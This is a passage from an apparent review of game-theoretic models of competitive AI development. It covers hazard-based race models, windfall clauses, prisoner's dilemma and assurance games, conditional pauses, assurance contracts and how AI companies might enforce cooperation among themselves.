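The evidence that people became unsafe because they were falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just been safe, being one step further ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and lost significance when the analysis left out the participant's first-round choice. When the participant had just been unsafe and the rival safe, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns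 only after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

Playing for £2 is also very different from running a company, and the risk in this experiment threatened only the player who took it. The experiment still suggests that a heavy personal penalty may not be enough to deter people from taking risks in a race, and that many respond to what a rival does.

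### The price of a month's delay

Gan analyzes a model in which AI developers share the danger, and calculates how much another month's delay would have to reduce that danger before a racing lab would accept it. Three labs are in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend making its AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all three.

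Slowing down helps because it gives safety research more time. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. But slowing down also means spending more months with AI that is already dangerous, so each extra month of delay helps less than the one before.

Gan measures danger by the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the hazard over time. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12%, which corresponds to about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The gap between the two figures widens as the danger grows, and a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 139%.

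A lab weighs up a month's delay as follows. If there is no catastrophe, each lab is worth 1 at the end of the takeoff period, and the one that becomes the commercial leader gains a further 3. With equal chances, each lab expects to be worth 2. The delay has two costs:

- The lab receives its money a month later, which costs it 0.25% of its value at an interest rate of 3% a year.
- Its chance of becoming the leader falls by about 1.7 percentage points. This costs it 0.05, or 2.5% of its value.

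The lab therefore loses 2.75% of its value, and it will accept the delay only if its risk of losing everything falls by at least as much. But a lab that slows down alone reduces only the danger from its own research, which is a third of the total. A month's delay is therefore worthwhile for the lab only if the same delay by all three labs would cut the industry's cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

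That 8.3% consists of 0.25% for the later payment, 0.50% for the lab counting only a third of the hazard, and 7.5% for the contest. It would lower a 75% probability of catastrophe to about 73%, so it is not a fall of 8.3 percentage points in that probability.

Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together and nobody's chance of becoming the leader changes. They then accept another month if it cuts the cumulative hazard by only 0.25%, a thirty-third of what racing labs require. This is what happens in each case:

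| What affects the labs' decisions | Cut in hazard they require for another month | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest, and each counts only its share of the hazard | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest, but each counts all the hazard from its own research | 2.75% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts only its share of the hazard | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
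| A common rule | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger due to the contest depends on which of the two causes one removes first. If the contest goes first, the probability falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total improvement from removing both causes. If each lab first starts counting all the hazard from its own research, the probability falls to 33%, and ending the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%.

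The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a reduction in the hazard to justify any loss from delay, including what it would lose in the contest. Removing either cause therefore also weakens the effect of the other.

The common rule in this model nearly halts capability research. Labs spend 50% of their computing power on it when they race, but only 0.06% under the rule. They still finish in under six years because their computing power doubles every six months. By the end, 0.06% of it is more than all the computing power they had at the start. A rule that could delay the finish by no more than a year would lower the probability of catastrophe only to 47%.

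### How far to trust the numbers

Gan says the inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the intensity of the contest at the level that would lead them to choose that amount. The 7.5% for the contest is therefore what was left to explain after counting the other costs, and nobody has measured it in the AI industry.

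The results depend a good deal on the starting probability. If it is 25% instead of 75%, racing labs will accept another month for a cut in cumulative hazard of only 1.7%. A common rule then lowers the probability to about 4%, and the contest accounts for an average of 44% of that improvement, instead of 65%.

The method fails when the starting probability is below about 12%. The interest lost by waiting and labs' neglect of one another's losses are then enough to make labs use more than half of their computing power for capability research, which leaves nothing to attribute to the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, but those estimates do not assume development at full speed. Gan reasonably expects the probability to be higher under that assumption.

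The method also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The danger is then concentrated in so little time that getting through it quickly has its own advantages. A lab whose rivals spent half of their computing power on capability research would do better either to stop almost completely or to go as fast as it could. The contest still matters in a short takeoff period. If Gan keeps its intensity from the main example, labs race even harder.

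The common rule is best for the labs, but not necessarily for everyone else. Gan leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and its gains from having better AI sooner. Including the losses would favour going even more slowly, and including the gains would favour going faster.

If slowing down makes development safer and each lab ignores some of the harm it does to the others, competing labs go faster than they would jointly choose to go. This conclusion does not depend on the exact figures, but how much faster they go is much less certain.

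### Measures short of a common rule

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace on its own, the other two reduce their capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. The rivals slow down a little because each is now more likely to become the leader, so another month's lead increases its expected winnings by a smaller proportion. In other versions of the model, they may speed up instead.

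One lab's restraint therefore does some good in this example, but that lab gives up nearly all its chance of winning the prize. A promise by all three to slow down would not last without enforcement either, since each lab would gain by breaking it.

Safety audits have a different weakness, which is that they leave labs free to speed up. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates what would happen if the labs had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety research, up from 5%. They would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. The calculation does not measure how well the audits would work.

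More surprisingly, if all the labs published their capability research at once, they would slow to the common rule's pace on their own. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all three. A lab that did a little more research would bring the finish slightly closer for everyone and raise the shared danger in the same proportion. It would therefore have to weigh the whole danger of finishing a month sooner against 0.25%, just as labs do under a common rule.

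The model behind this result assumes that labs lose nothing by using computing power for research that everyone shares. In reality, that computing power could serve paying customers, so each lab would probably prefer to let the others do the research and copy the results. Capability research would then have the same free-rider problem as the shared pot in the four-developer game. That might slow development even more, but labs would also have a strong reason to keep their best findings secret. Even a short delay before publication would give a lab a lead and bring back part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings, and Gan does not model what they would do with them.

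### The number of competitors

Adding competitors usually makes these races more dangerous, because each lab bears a smaller share of the harm it does and has more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's main example, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The example assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the total danger at a given speed. When Gan instead let every new lab add its own danger, the total risk still rose in every case from one lab to five, although each lab may go more slowly as others join.

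In Gan's model, new labs bring their own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead considers an industry with a fixed amount of resources, which is closer to what would happen if a government broke up a large AI company. According to Gan, the paper found that dividing the industry among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

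In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when teams know their own capability but not that of others. With enmity at 0.5 and capability ranging only from 0 to 1, skipping precautions can make up for any lack of skill, and the risk is 56% with two teams and 72% with five. If capability ranges from 0 to 5, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

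Merging AI companies would therefore probably make the race safer, but that is not enough to recommend it. None of these models includes the higher prices that customers might pay, or the danger of giving one company so much power.

### Shrinking the prize

Giving the winner less can also make a race less intense. To spread the benefits of AI more fairly, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which AI companies would promise to give away a large share of any extremely high profits. Bova, Müller and Harack showed in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that the clause could also make development safer.

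They added the clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose two companies with an enmity of 0.5 know each other's capabilities, which range from 0 to 2. Each values a win of its own at 1 and a win by its rival at 0.5. Suppose also that each would value the whole prize at 0.7 if it went to good causes, whichever company gave it away. Their formulas then give these results:

| Share of the prize that the winner gives away | Risk of disaster | Average payoff for each company |
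|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0% | 0.70 |

The companies gain by promising to give everything away, because neither then has a reason to care which of them wins, so both can be careful. They would still gain if they valued the donation at only 0.6. The more dangerous the race, the less they have to value the donation for the promise to be worthwhile. The risk falls to zero only because competition is the sole cause of accidents in this model, whereas a real company could make a terrible mistake without pressure from a rival.

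Gan's model also supports making the prize smaller. In the model, each lab is worth 1, and the commercial leader gains a further 3. If the winner gave away two-thirds of that gain and placed no value on the donation, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

A company might stay out and hope that the others sign. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company can benefit from the others' promises without making one. But this also gives each company a veto, and a leader far enough ahead to win without cutting corners would have no reason to give up part of its prize.

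Companies could also break their promises. Bova and colleagues calculated that a company seldom has a reason to leave the agreement once it learns how well it is doing in the race, because the agreement still makes a disaster less likely. But after a company won, the race would be over, so keeping its promise would no longer make it safer, and breaking the promise could save it a fortune. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that such a company might even be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The prize could also include influence or military power, which are much harder to give away than money.

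## Holding back on condition that rivals do

A company that breaks a promise to slow down gains an advantage only until its rivals notice, because they can then speed up too. If the companies expect to compete for years, the prospect of that response may keep them all to the promise.

### What repetition changes

Suppose two developers decide every month whether to hold back or race. Each gets 3 in a month when both hold back and 1 in a month when both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if there were only one month, both would race.

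Now suppose each developer holds back until the other races, and from then on races forever. Game theorists call this a "grim trigger". A developer that cheats gets 5 this month instead of 3, but 1 instead of 3 in every later month. It gains 2 once and then loses 2 again and again. If next month counts for *w* times as much as this month, the month after counts for *w*², and so on, so the losses add up to

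2 × *w* ÷ (1 − *w*).

This is at least 2 when *w* is at least 0.5, so the threat works if next month counts for at least half as much as this one.

Slow detection weakens the threat. If the other developer notices only after *k* months, the cheat gains 2 in each of those months before it starts to lose, and the threat works only if *w*^*k* is at least 0.5. This means *w* has to be at least about 0.79 for a delay of three months and about 0.94 for a delay of a year.

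Few companies care much less about next month than about this one, but the weight *w* also falls if the competition might end, which makes these conditions harder to meet. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody wins for good, *w* can't be above 0.9, and the threat works only if rivals notice cheating within six months.

The threat has other weaknesses. Racing every month is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If one developer wrongly concludes that the other has raced, the permanent race that follows hurts both equally. And if both know which month will be the last, they will race in it, because there is no later month in which to retaliate. Knowing that, they have no reason to hold back in the month before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so they race from the start.

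### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

If developers are in an assurance game, each already prefers to hold back as long as the others do, so they need confidence in one another more than they need threats. Three recent models differ on whether developers are in such a game.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries, such as the United States and China, that each choose between careful and accelerated development. One of them is certain to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks that matter economically or militarily. If being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, two countries that choose the same pace have even chances and get 60 each on average. If a country that accelerates alone has an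 80% chance of being first, accelerating raises its average by 24.

But if either country accelerates, both bear a cost that represents the added danger. If that cost is below 24, each country does better to accelerate whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 24, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is, and they are in an assurance game. In general, the cost has to exceed

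(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*),

where *A* and *B* are the values of being first and second, and *x* is a careful country's chance of beating a rival that accelerates.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the danger alike. In their model, if one country instead rated the danger at 40 and the other at 10, the second would accelerate whatever the first did. The first would then accelerate too, because holding back alone would prevent nothing.

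They also consider countries that choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Suppose there is a 10% chance of that in each round, and that careful and accelerated development earn the same until then. By their formulas, a grim trigger then sustains careful development if the shared cost is above 2.4, a tenth of the threshold when countries choose only once. If the chance is 50% in each round, the cost has to be above 12. The threat is therefore weakest when AGI is close, which may also be when caution matters most. If a country could accelerate for three rounds before its rival noticed, the cost would have to be above 6.5 with the 10% chance.

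Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other, and deploying it costs 10. It has an 80% chance of being safe, and otherwise causes a disaster in which each player loses 500. The first to deploy then expects 80 − 100 − 10, or −30. The other expects −100, because it bears the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize.

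Deploying first is therefore better by 70. If each player lost 5,000 in the disaster, the payoffs would be −930 and −1,000, and the difference would still be 70. The loss cancels out because it appears in both payoffs. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In this example, the region runs from 12.5 to 137.5 when the loss is 500, and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

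Players who trust their own precautions more than their rival's have a further reason to hurry. If a player thinks the rival's AI has only a 70% chance of being safe, coming second is worth −150, and the advantage of deploying first rises to 120. This added advantage does grow with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of AGI could be the most eager to build it first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that a high enough risk can stop a race. In their model, two firms keep advancing until they choose to stop, and a firm that has stopped still earns money from the technology it has built. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is advancing, and it would end both firms' profits forever.

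The figures that Fudenberg and Koh use as an illustration can be read as yearly rates. Each firm starts with a profit of 1 a year. Its own progress adds 50% a year, its rival's progress takes away 25%, and it discounts future profits at 10% a year. The hazard is 100% a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within the first year. Each firm's expected profits are worth 10 today if both stop, since each then earns 1 a year forever, but only 1.2 if both race until disaster strikes.

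The table compares the payoffs in the three models. Only the order within a row matters.

| Situation | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries, shared cost of 10 | 60 | 74 | 50 | 26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Two countries, shared cost of 40 | 60 | 44 | 20 | −4 | Assurance game |
| Deploying an AGI that may cause a disaster | 0 | −30 | −65 | −100 | Assurance game |
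| Two firms, hazard of 45% a year | 10 | 20 | 3.3 | 1.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Two firms, hazard of 100% a year | 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | Assurance game |

In every row, a player that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. The disagreement is about what to do if the rival might hold back.

Tan hardly considers the possibility that nobody deploys. Tan compares being first with being second, which makes sense only if somebody will deploy. The table adds the case where nobody does, with a payoff of 0 to both players, and each then prefers to wait if the other will. Tan similarly explains the difference from the RAND model by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice before the race begins, while in Tan's model the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. Tan also accepts that a player would wait if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could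 not deploy for a long time. But a player that saw its rival nearly ready might rush out an unsafe system first.

The cancellation is correct, but it shows only that fear of a disaster will not restrain a player who is sure that the other will go ahead. Two players who both fear the disaster may still be able to stop together.

Whether a firm will stop when its rival does also depends on how large the danger is compared with the reward for continuing. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose progress adds 50% a year to its profits will stop beside a stopped rival only if the hazard is above 50% a year. Between 25% and 50%, both firms would be better off stopping together, but neither would stay stopped. Below 25%, both would rather race. Few people think the hazard from AI is as high as 25% a year, so on these figures, companies that cared only about profit would have no interest in a joint pause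 at present. Companies that also count the harm to everyone else would want one at a much lower hazard.

### Why faster detection can hurt

In an assurance game, each side still has to believe that the other will stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival finds out only after an unpredictable delay. If the hazard is 100% a year and each firm is sure that the other is sensible, the delay hardly matters. As long as the average delay is under 15 years, a firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever.

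Doubt about the rival does much more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be either willing to stop in the right circumstances or so stubborn that it never will. Three zones result, depending on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing. If news of a stop takes two years on average, their formulas give these zones:

- **Low trust, below about 9%.** Both firms race until disaster strikes, in every equilibrium.
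- **Medium trust, from about 9% to 17%.** Willing firms may all stop at once, or they may race forever. Neither will stop first and hope that the other follows.
- **High trust, above about 17%.** Stopping first becomes worthwhile if the other firm would otherwise keep going, so a permanent race between two willing firms becomes less likely. If each firm thinks the chances are even that the other is willing, the probability of such a race is at most about 4%.

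The percentages are low because the assumed danger is so great that even a small chance of ending the race is valuable. If the danger were smaller, firms would need more trust to hold back.

One might expect faster detection always to help, but it also makes it cheaper to let the other firm go first. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is willing to stop. A firm could stop at an agreed time, keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, stop first in the hope that the other will follow, or never stop. On average, these choices are worth:

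| Average delay before the news arrives | Stop at the agreed time | Wait for proof | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.67 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| One year | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Six months | 1.67 | 1.87 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes two years to arrive, a firm that waits for it runs the risk of disaster for so long that it does better to stop at the agreed time. If the delay is one year, waiting is the better choice. But if both firms wait, neither sees any proof, and stopping first is still worse than never stopping. The shorter delay therefore breaks the agreement, and both firms race. If the delay is six months, stopping first is better than never stopping, so a permanent race is no longer certain. It is still quite possible, because the formula guarantees only that two willing firms will avoid it at least 41% of the time.

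When trust is very low, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, though a large one would help. At even odds this danger does not arise, because the firms stay in the high-trust zone whether the news takes two years or two weeks to arrive.

These results depend on the danger ending when development does. Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a version in which existing AI remains dangerous after everyone has stopped. Stopping then doesn't remove the existing hazard, so a firm is deterred only by how much worse the hazard would get if it continued. A firm that already faces great danger has less future profit to protect, so a higher existing danger may make it race for longer.

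### Slowing down without stopping

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months later, firms can resume work after a pause or merely slow down. Safety work advances at its own steady speed, and firms that keep pace with it run no risk. If the leader gets ahead of it, both firms are in danger until safety work catches up, even if they pause.

Suppose safety work can keep up with AI that advances at half its maximum speed. At full speed, a firm's own progress adds 50% a year to its profits, and its rival's progress takes away 25%. Two firms that race together therefore see their profits grow by 25% a year, while two that keep to half speed see them grow by 12.5%. Whether they hold back depends on the hazard they face when AI is ahead of safety:

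- Below 12.5% a year, the extra growth from racing together is worth more than the safety they would lose. Racing is an equilibrium, and keeping to the safe pace is not.
- Between 12.5% and 25% a year, both are equilibria. Each firm holds back if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race.
- Above 25% a year, the safe pace is an equilibrium and racing is not. The 25% is what a firm gains by moving at full speed instead of half speed while its rival's pace stays the same. When the hazard is higher than that, a leading firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

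The two limits fall when safety work gets faster. If safety work could keep up with AI development at 80% of full speed, the limits would be 5% and 10%, because firms would give up less by waiting for it. Better safety research can therefore make restraint easier to agree on, as well as reducing the danger directly.

In the restrained equilibrium, the leader may have to hold back while its rival goes at full speed and catches up. The leader won't hold back if AI is already far ahead of safety work, because it would lose too much growth and spend too long in danger before safety caught up. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach early than late.

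In the middle range, a grim trigger can hold the agreement together, since each firm knows that leaving it would start a permanent race. The threat is weaker if a firm can build a lead in secret. Suppose AI earns money and causes danger only once the firm deploys it, and that rivals also learn about it only then. With future profits discounted at 30% a year, the formulas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* give the longest delay between building a model and deploying it at which the firms can still keep to the safe pace:

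| Yearly hazard when AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay that still allows restraint |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 13% | Just under 3 months |
| 15% | 14 months |
| 20% | 4 years and 6 months |
| 30% | Any |

A firm that cheats during the delay gets ahead before its rival can respond and keeps that lead in the race that follows. If the danger is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile, even a few months of secrecy will make restraint fail. Secrecy also means that firms may race at any level of danger, even 30%, if each expects the other to be racing already. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms would benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for example to evaluators who work inside the company.

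But the assumption that an undeployed model is harmless is doubtful. A company can use such a model to speed up its own research, and thieves can steal it. Secret progress may therefore be dangerous even before deployment, as well as hard for rivals to respond to.

### What developers said and did in 2026

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take these answers to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, as in an assurance game.

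Hassabis's answer does point that way. Amodei's would fit a prisoner's dilemma just as well, because in both games everyone prefers joint restraint to a joint race. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a company would keep to a pause it could secretly break. Still, companies that cared only about profit would hardly want a pause unless the danger were very high, so both men presumably think it is, or care about more than profit.

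In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and more signed later. The statement did not ask any company to slow down. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

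Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in an assurance game because a company willing to hold back may still race if it doesn't know that others are willing too, or doesn't know that they know it is willing. A public list of names helps companies learn both things.

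Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do when it mattered. A company that wanted to race while its rivals slowed down would also have a reason to express support.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments would continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

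The gap between six weeks and three days is plausible, since other companies carried on and Anthropic's own research did not stop. Three days is a much smaller benefit than Gan's model gives for one lab that adopts a safe pace alone, but the lab in the model almost halts its capability research for years. The main value of Anthropic's delay may be its effect on rivals. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* doubt one another's willingness to stop. A company that gives something up provides some evidence that it is willing, though a six-week delay is weak evidence.

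### Whether to pause alone

In the autumn of 2026, people argued publicly about how much a company should do before its rivals agree to anything. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander still supported campaigning for a global pause but objected to people who campaigned mainly or only for companies to stop on their own.

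Alexander had earlier complained that people confuse a joint pause with a unilateral one. In his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models, while people go on using the existing ones. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead, as if only the United States would pause. The supporter grants that there are better objections, for example that China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat in secret.

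In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a company pausing alone. He argues that a better version is limited or conditional. The company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps its smaller research on capabilities too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company starts training again.

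A pause like this risks much less than a permanent stop. Suppose a month in which both companies hold back is worth 3 to each, as before, and a month in which both race is worth 1, but racing alone now brings only 2, which makes this an assurance game. A company that pauses alone for three months gets 0 a month instead of 1, so it loses 3. If its rival then joins it and the pause lasts another two years, the company gains 2 a month for 24 months, or 48. The pause is therefore worth trying if the rival has at least a 1-in-16 chance of joining.

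The calculation leaves out the possibility that the company never regains its lead, which would make the trial a bigger loss. If the payoff for racing alone were 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would benefit from the pause and would join it only if it feared retaliation later. Irving's proposal therefore depends partly on which game the companies are in. Nobody knows this for certain, and a short pause by one company is one of the few ways to find out.

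Irving and Alexander also disagree about whether a conditional promise is easier to get. It seems that it should be, since a company willing to pause alone should also be willing to pause if others do. Irving answers that a conditional promise differs because it requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. Suppose a competitor says that it has stopped training frontier models but continues to buy chips and hire researchers. The company must decide whether this counts as a pause, and its managers will be under pressure to give the answer that suits the business. A company that pauses alone can define the pause in terms of its own existing teams and projects.

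Both points seem right. A company that makes a conditional promise sacrifices less but has to exercise more judgement. A report summarised by Fudan University supports the conditional approach, arguing that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. It favours a simultaneous pause by frontier laboratories in several countries, with effective checks. Mowshowitz starts from the opposite presumption, that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. That argument is as much moral as strategic, so calculating how rivals will respond can't settle it.

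Amodei has long favoured another way of going first, which he calls the "race to the top". A company adopts a responsible practice, shows that it works, and relies on recruits, customers and the press to push rivals into copying it. In an essay discussed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in it. This can make it in a rival's own interest to adopt the practice, whatever others do. The approach probably works better for safety tests than for slowing down, because a company that falls behind may lose the recruits and customers who gave it influence. Mowshowitz adds that a company that stays at the frontier to set an example also pushes the others to go faster.

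### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract lets people make a conditional promise without having to guess what rivals will do. Each person promises to contribute only if enough others promise too. If too few sign, nobody owes anything. Many crowdfunding campaigns work this way, charging backers only if the project reaches its target. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed the idea for public goods in 1989.

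Suppose a shared safety laboratory would cost 100 and be worth 30 to each of five companies. None of them would pay for it alone. Under a contract, each would pay 20, but only if all five sign. A company that expects the others to sign gains 10 by signing. If it refuses, there is no laboratory, so it can't free ride. If it signs and another company refuses, it loses nothing.

If the contract took effect with four signatures, at 25 each, a signer would gain 5, while the company that stayed out would gain 30. Each of the five would then hope to be the one left out, as in a volunteer's dilemma. Requiring everyone to sign avoids this. But as with the windfall clause, it also gives each company a veto, which the company may use to demand a larger share of the benefits.

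Another problem is that a company loses nothing by refusing to sign if it expects the contract to fail anyway. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the "dominant assurance contract". An organiser charges each signer a fee if the contract succeeds and pays each signer a small sum if it fails. With a fee of, say, 2 and a payment of 1, a company gains 8 by signing if the other four sign and 1 if any of them refuses, so signing is better than refusing in both cases. The organiser earns 10 if the contract succeeds and loses at most 4 if it fails.

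This works well for money, which companies can deposit with a third party in advance and get back if the contract fails. Restraint is harder to guarantee, because a company that signs a contract to pause can still train a model in secret after the contract takes effect. The contract means no company has to pause first, but it doesn't prevent cheating. The companies would also have to agree on who counts as "everyone", how large a training run would break the pause, and who decides whether a breach has happened. In effect, they would be settling Irving's ambiguous cases before any of them knows whom the answers will favour.

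## Enforcement, and who bears its cost

A promise to slow down means little if nobody checks whether companies keep it, or if nothing happens to a company that breaks it. Checking and punishing cost money and make enemies, but they benefit everyone who wants the promise kept, including those who do neither. Leaving others to monitor and punish free riders is called second-order free riding, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn analysed in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem* (1989).

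Suppose the four developers with the shared pot will play again next year. This year three contributed and the fourth kept its 10. Any of the three can impose a penalty harsh enough to make the fourth contribute next year. Its 10 will then double to 20 in the pot, and each developer will get 5. The penalty is therefore worth 5 to each contributor, or 15 in total.

If the penalty costs 2 to impose, the three developers are in a volunteer's dilemma, because any of them would gain by imposing it alone but would gain more if another did. If it costs 6, none of them will impose it alone, although together they would gain 9. Punishment is then a public good with the same free-rider problem as the pot. The developers could agree to penalise anyone who fails to punish, but somebody would have to enforce that agreement too.

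The problem is often milder at this second level, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. It can also be easier to demand that others contribute than to contribute. Heckathorn used the term "hypocritical cooperation" for making that demand without contributing. An AI company that raced ahead while campaigning for strict limits on everyone would be an example, though its campaign might still do some good. Unlike punishment, monitoring is still needed when everyone complies, because inspectors have to keep checking to know that they do.

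### Experiments on punishment

People who cared only about money would never pay to punish a stranger they would not meet again. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), with 240 students playing a public goods game in groups of four. Each student had 20 units per round, and each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. In half the rounds, players could also pay 1 unit to take 3 from another player after seeing what everyone had contributed. No two students met twice, so nobody could profit from punishing someone.

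More than four-fifths of the players punished at least once. Over three-quarters contributed at least 15 of their 20 units in the last round with punishment, while more than half contributed nothing in the last round without it. Fehr and Gächter had found a similar effect in 2000. When groups changed every round, punishment raised average contributions from under 20% to nearly 60% of what players had. When the same four people stayed together, it raised them from under 40% to about 85%.

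Punishment also destroys money, in this case 4 units for every 1 the punisher spends. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton found that groups that could punish were no better off over 10 rounds than groups that could not, but earned more over 50, because by then they seldom needed to punish.

Players sometimes punish contributors as well as free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran much the same game with students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities, including Athens, Riyadh and Muscat, many players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 units out of 20 in Boston to under 6 in Athens. Punishing contributors was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people more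 readily excused tax evasion and similar cheating.

The result is a reason for caution about schemes in which companies penalise one another directly, even though a few students playing for small sums are a poor model of AI companies. A careless company could use the same power against a careful rival.

### Rules that users enforce themselves

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom found that communities that sustained shared resources for a long time tended to enforce their rules in similar ways. Users helped write the rules, and the monitors were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties started small and increased with repeated offences.

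Some of these communities needed almost no extra effort or money for monitoring. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers drew lots each September for named fishing spots, then each moved one spot along the coast every day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would go there anyway and see at once if someone else had taken it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine.

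An AI company cannot look into a rival's data centre in this way. But chip makers and cloud companies know roughly who is buying a lot of computing power, and outside evaluators who work inside a developer could see what it trains. Frontier developers could jointly hire such evaluators and pay for them with a levy on computing power. The evaluators might report a first breach to the other members, and the group could stop sharing its safety tests and its warnings about attacks with a repeat offender.

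The resource users Ostrom studied suffered most of the damage when their resource failed, but much of the damage from an AI accident could fall on people who had no part in writing the developers' rules. The developers would therefore probably write rules that were too weak.

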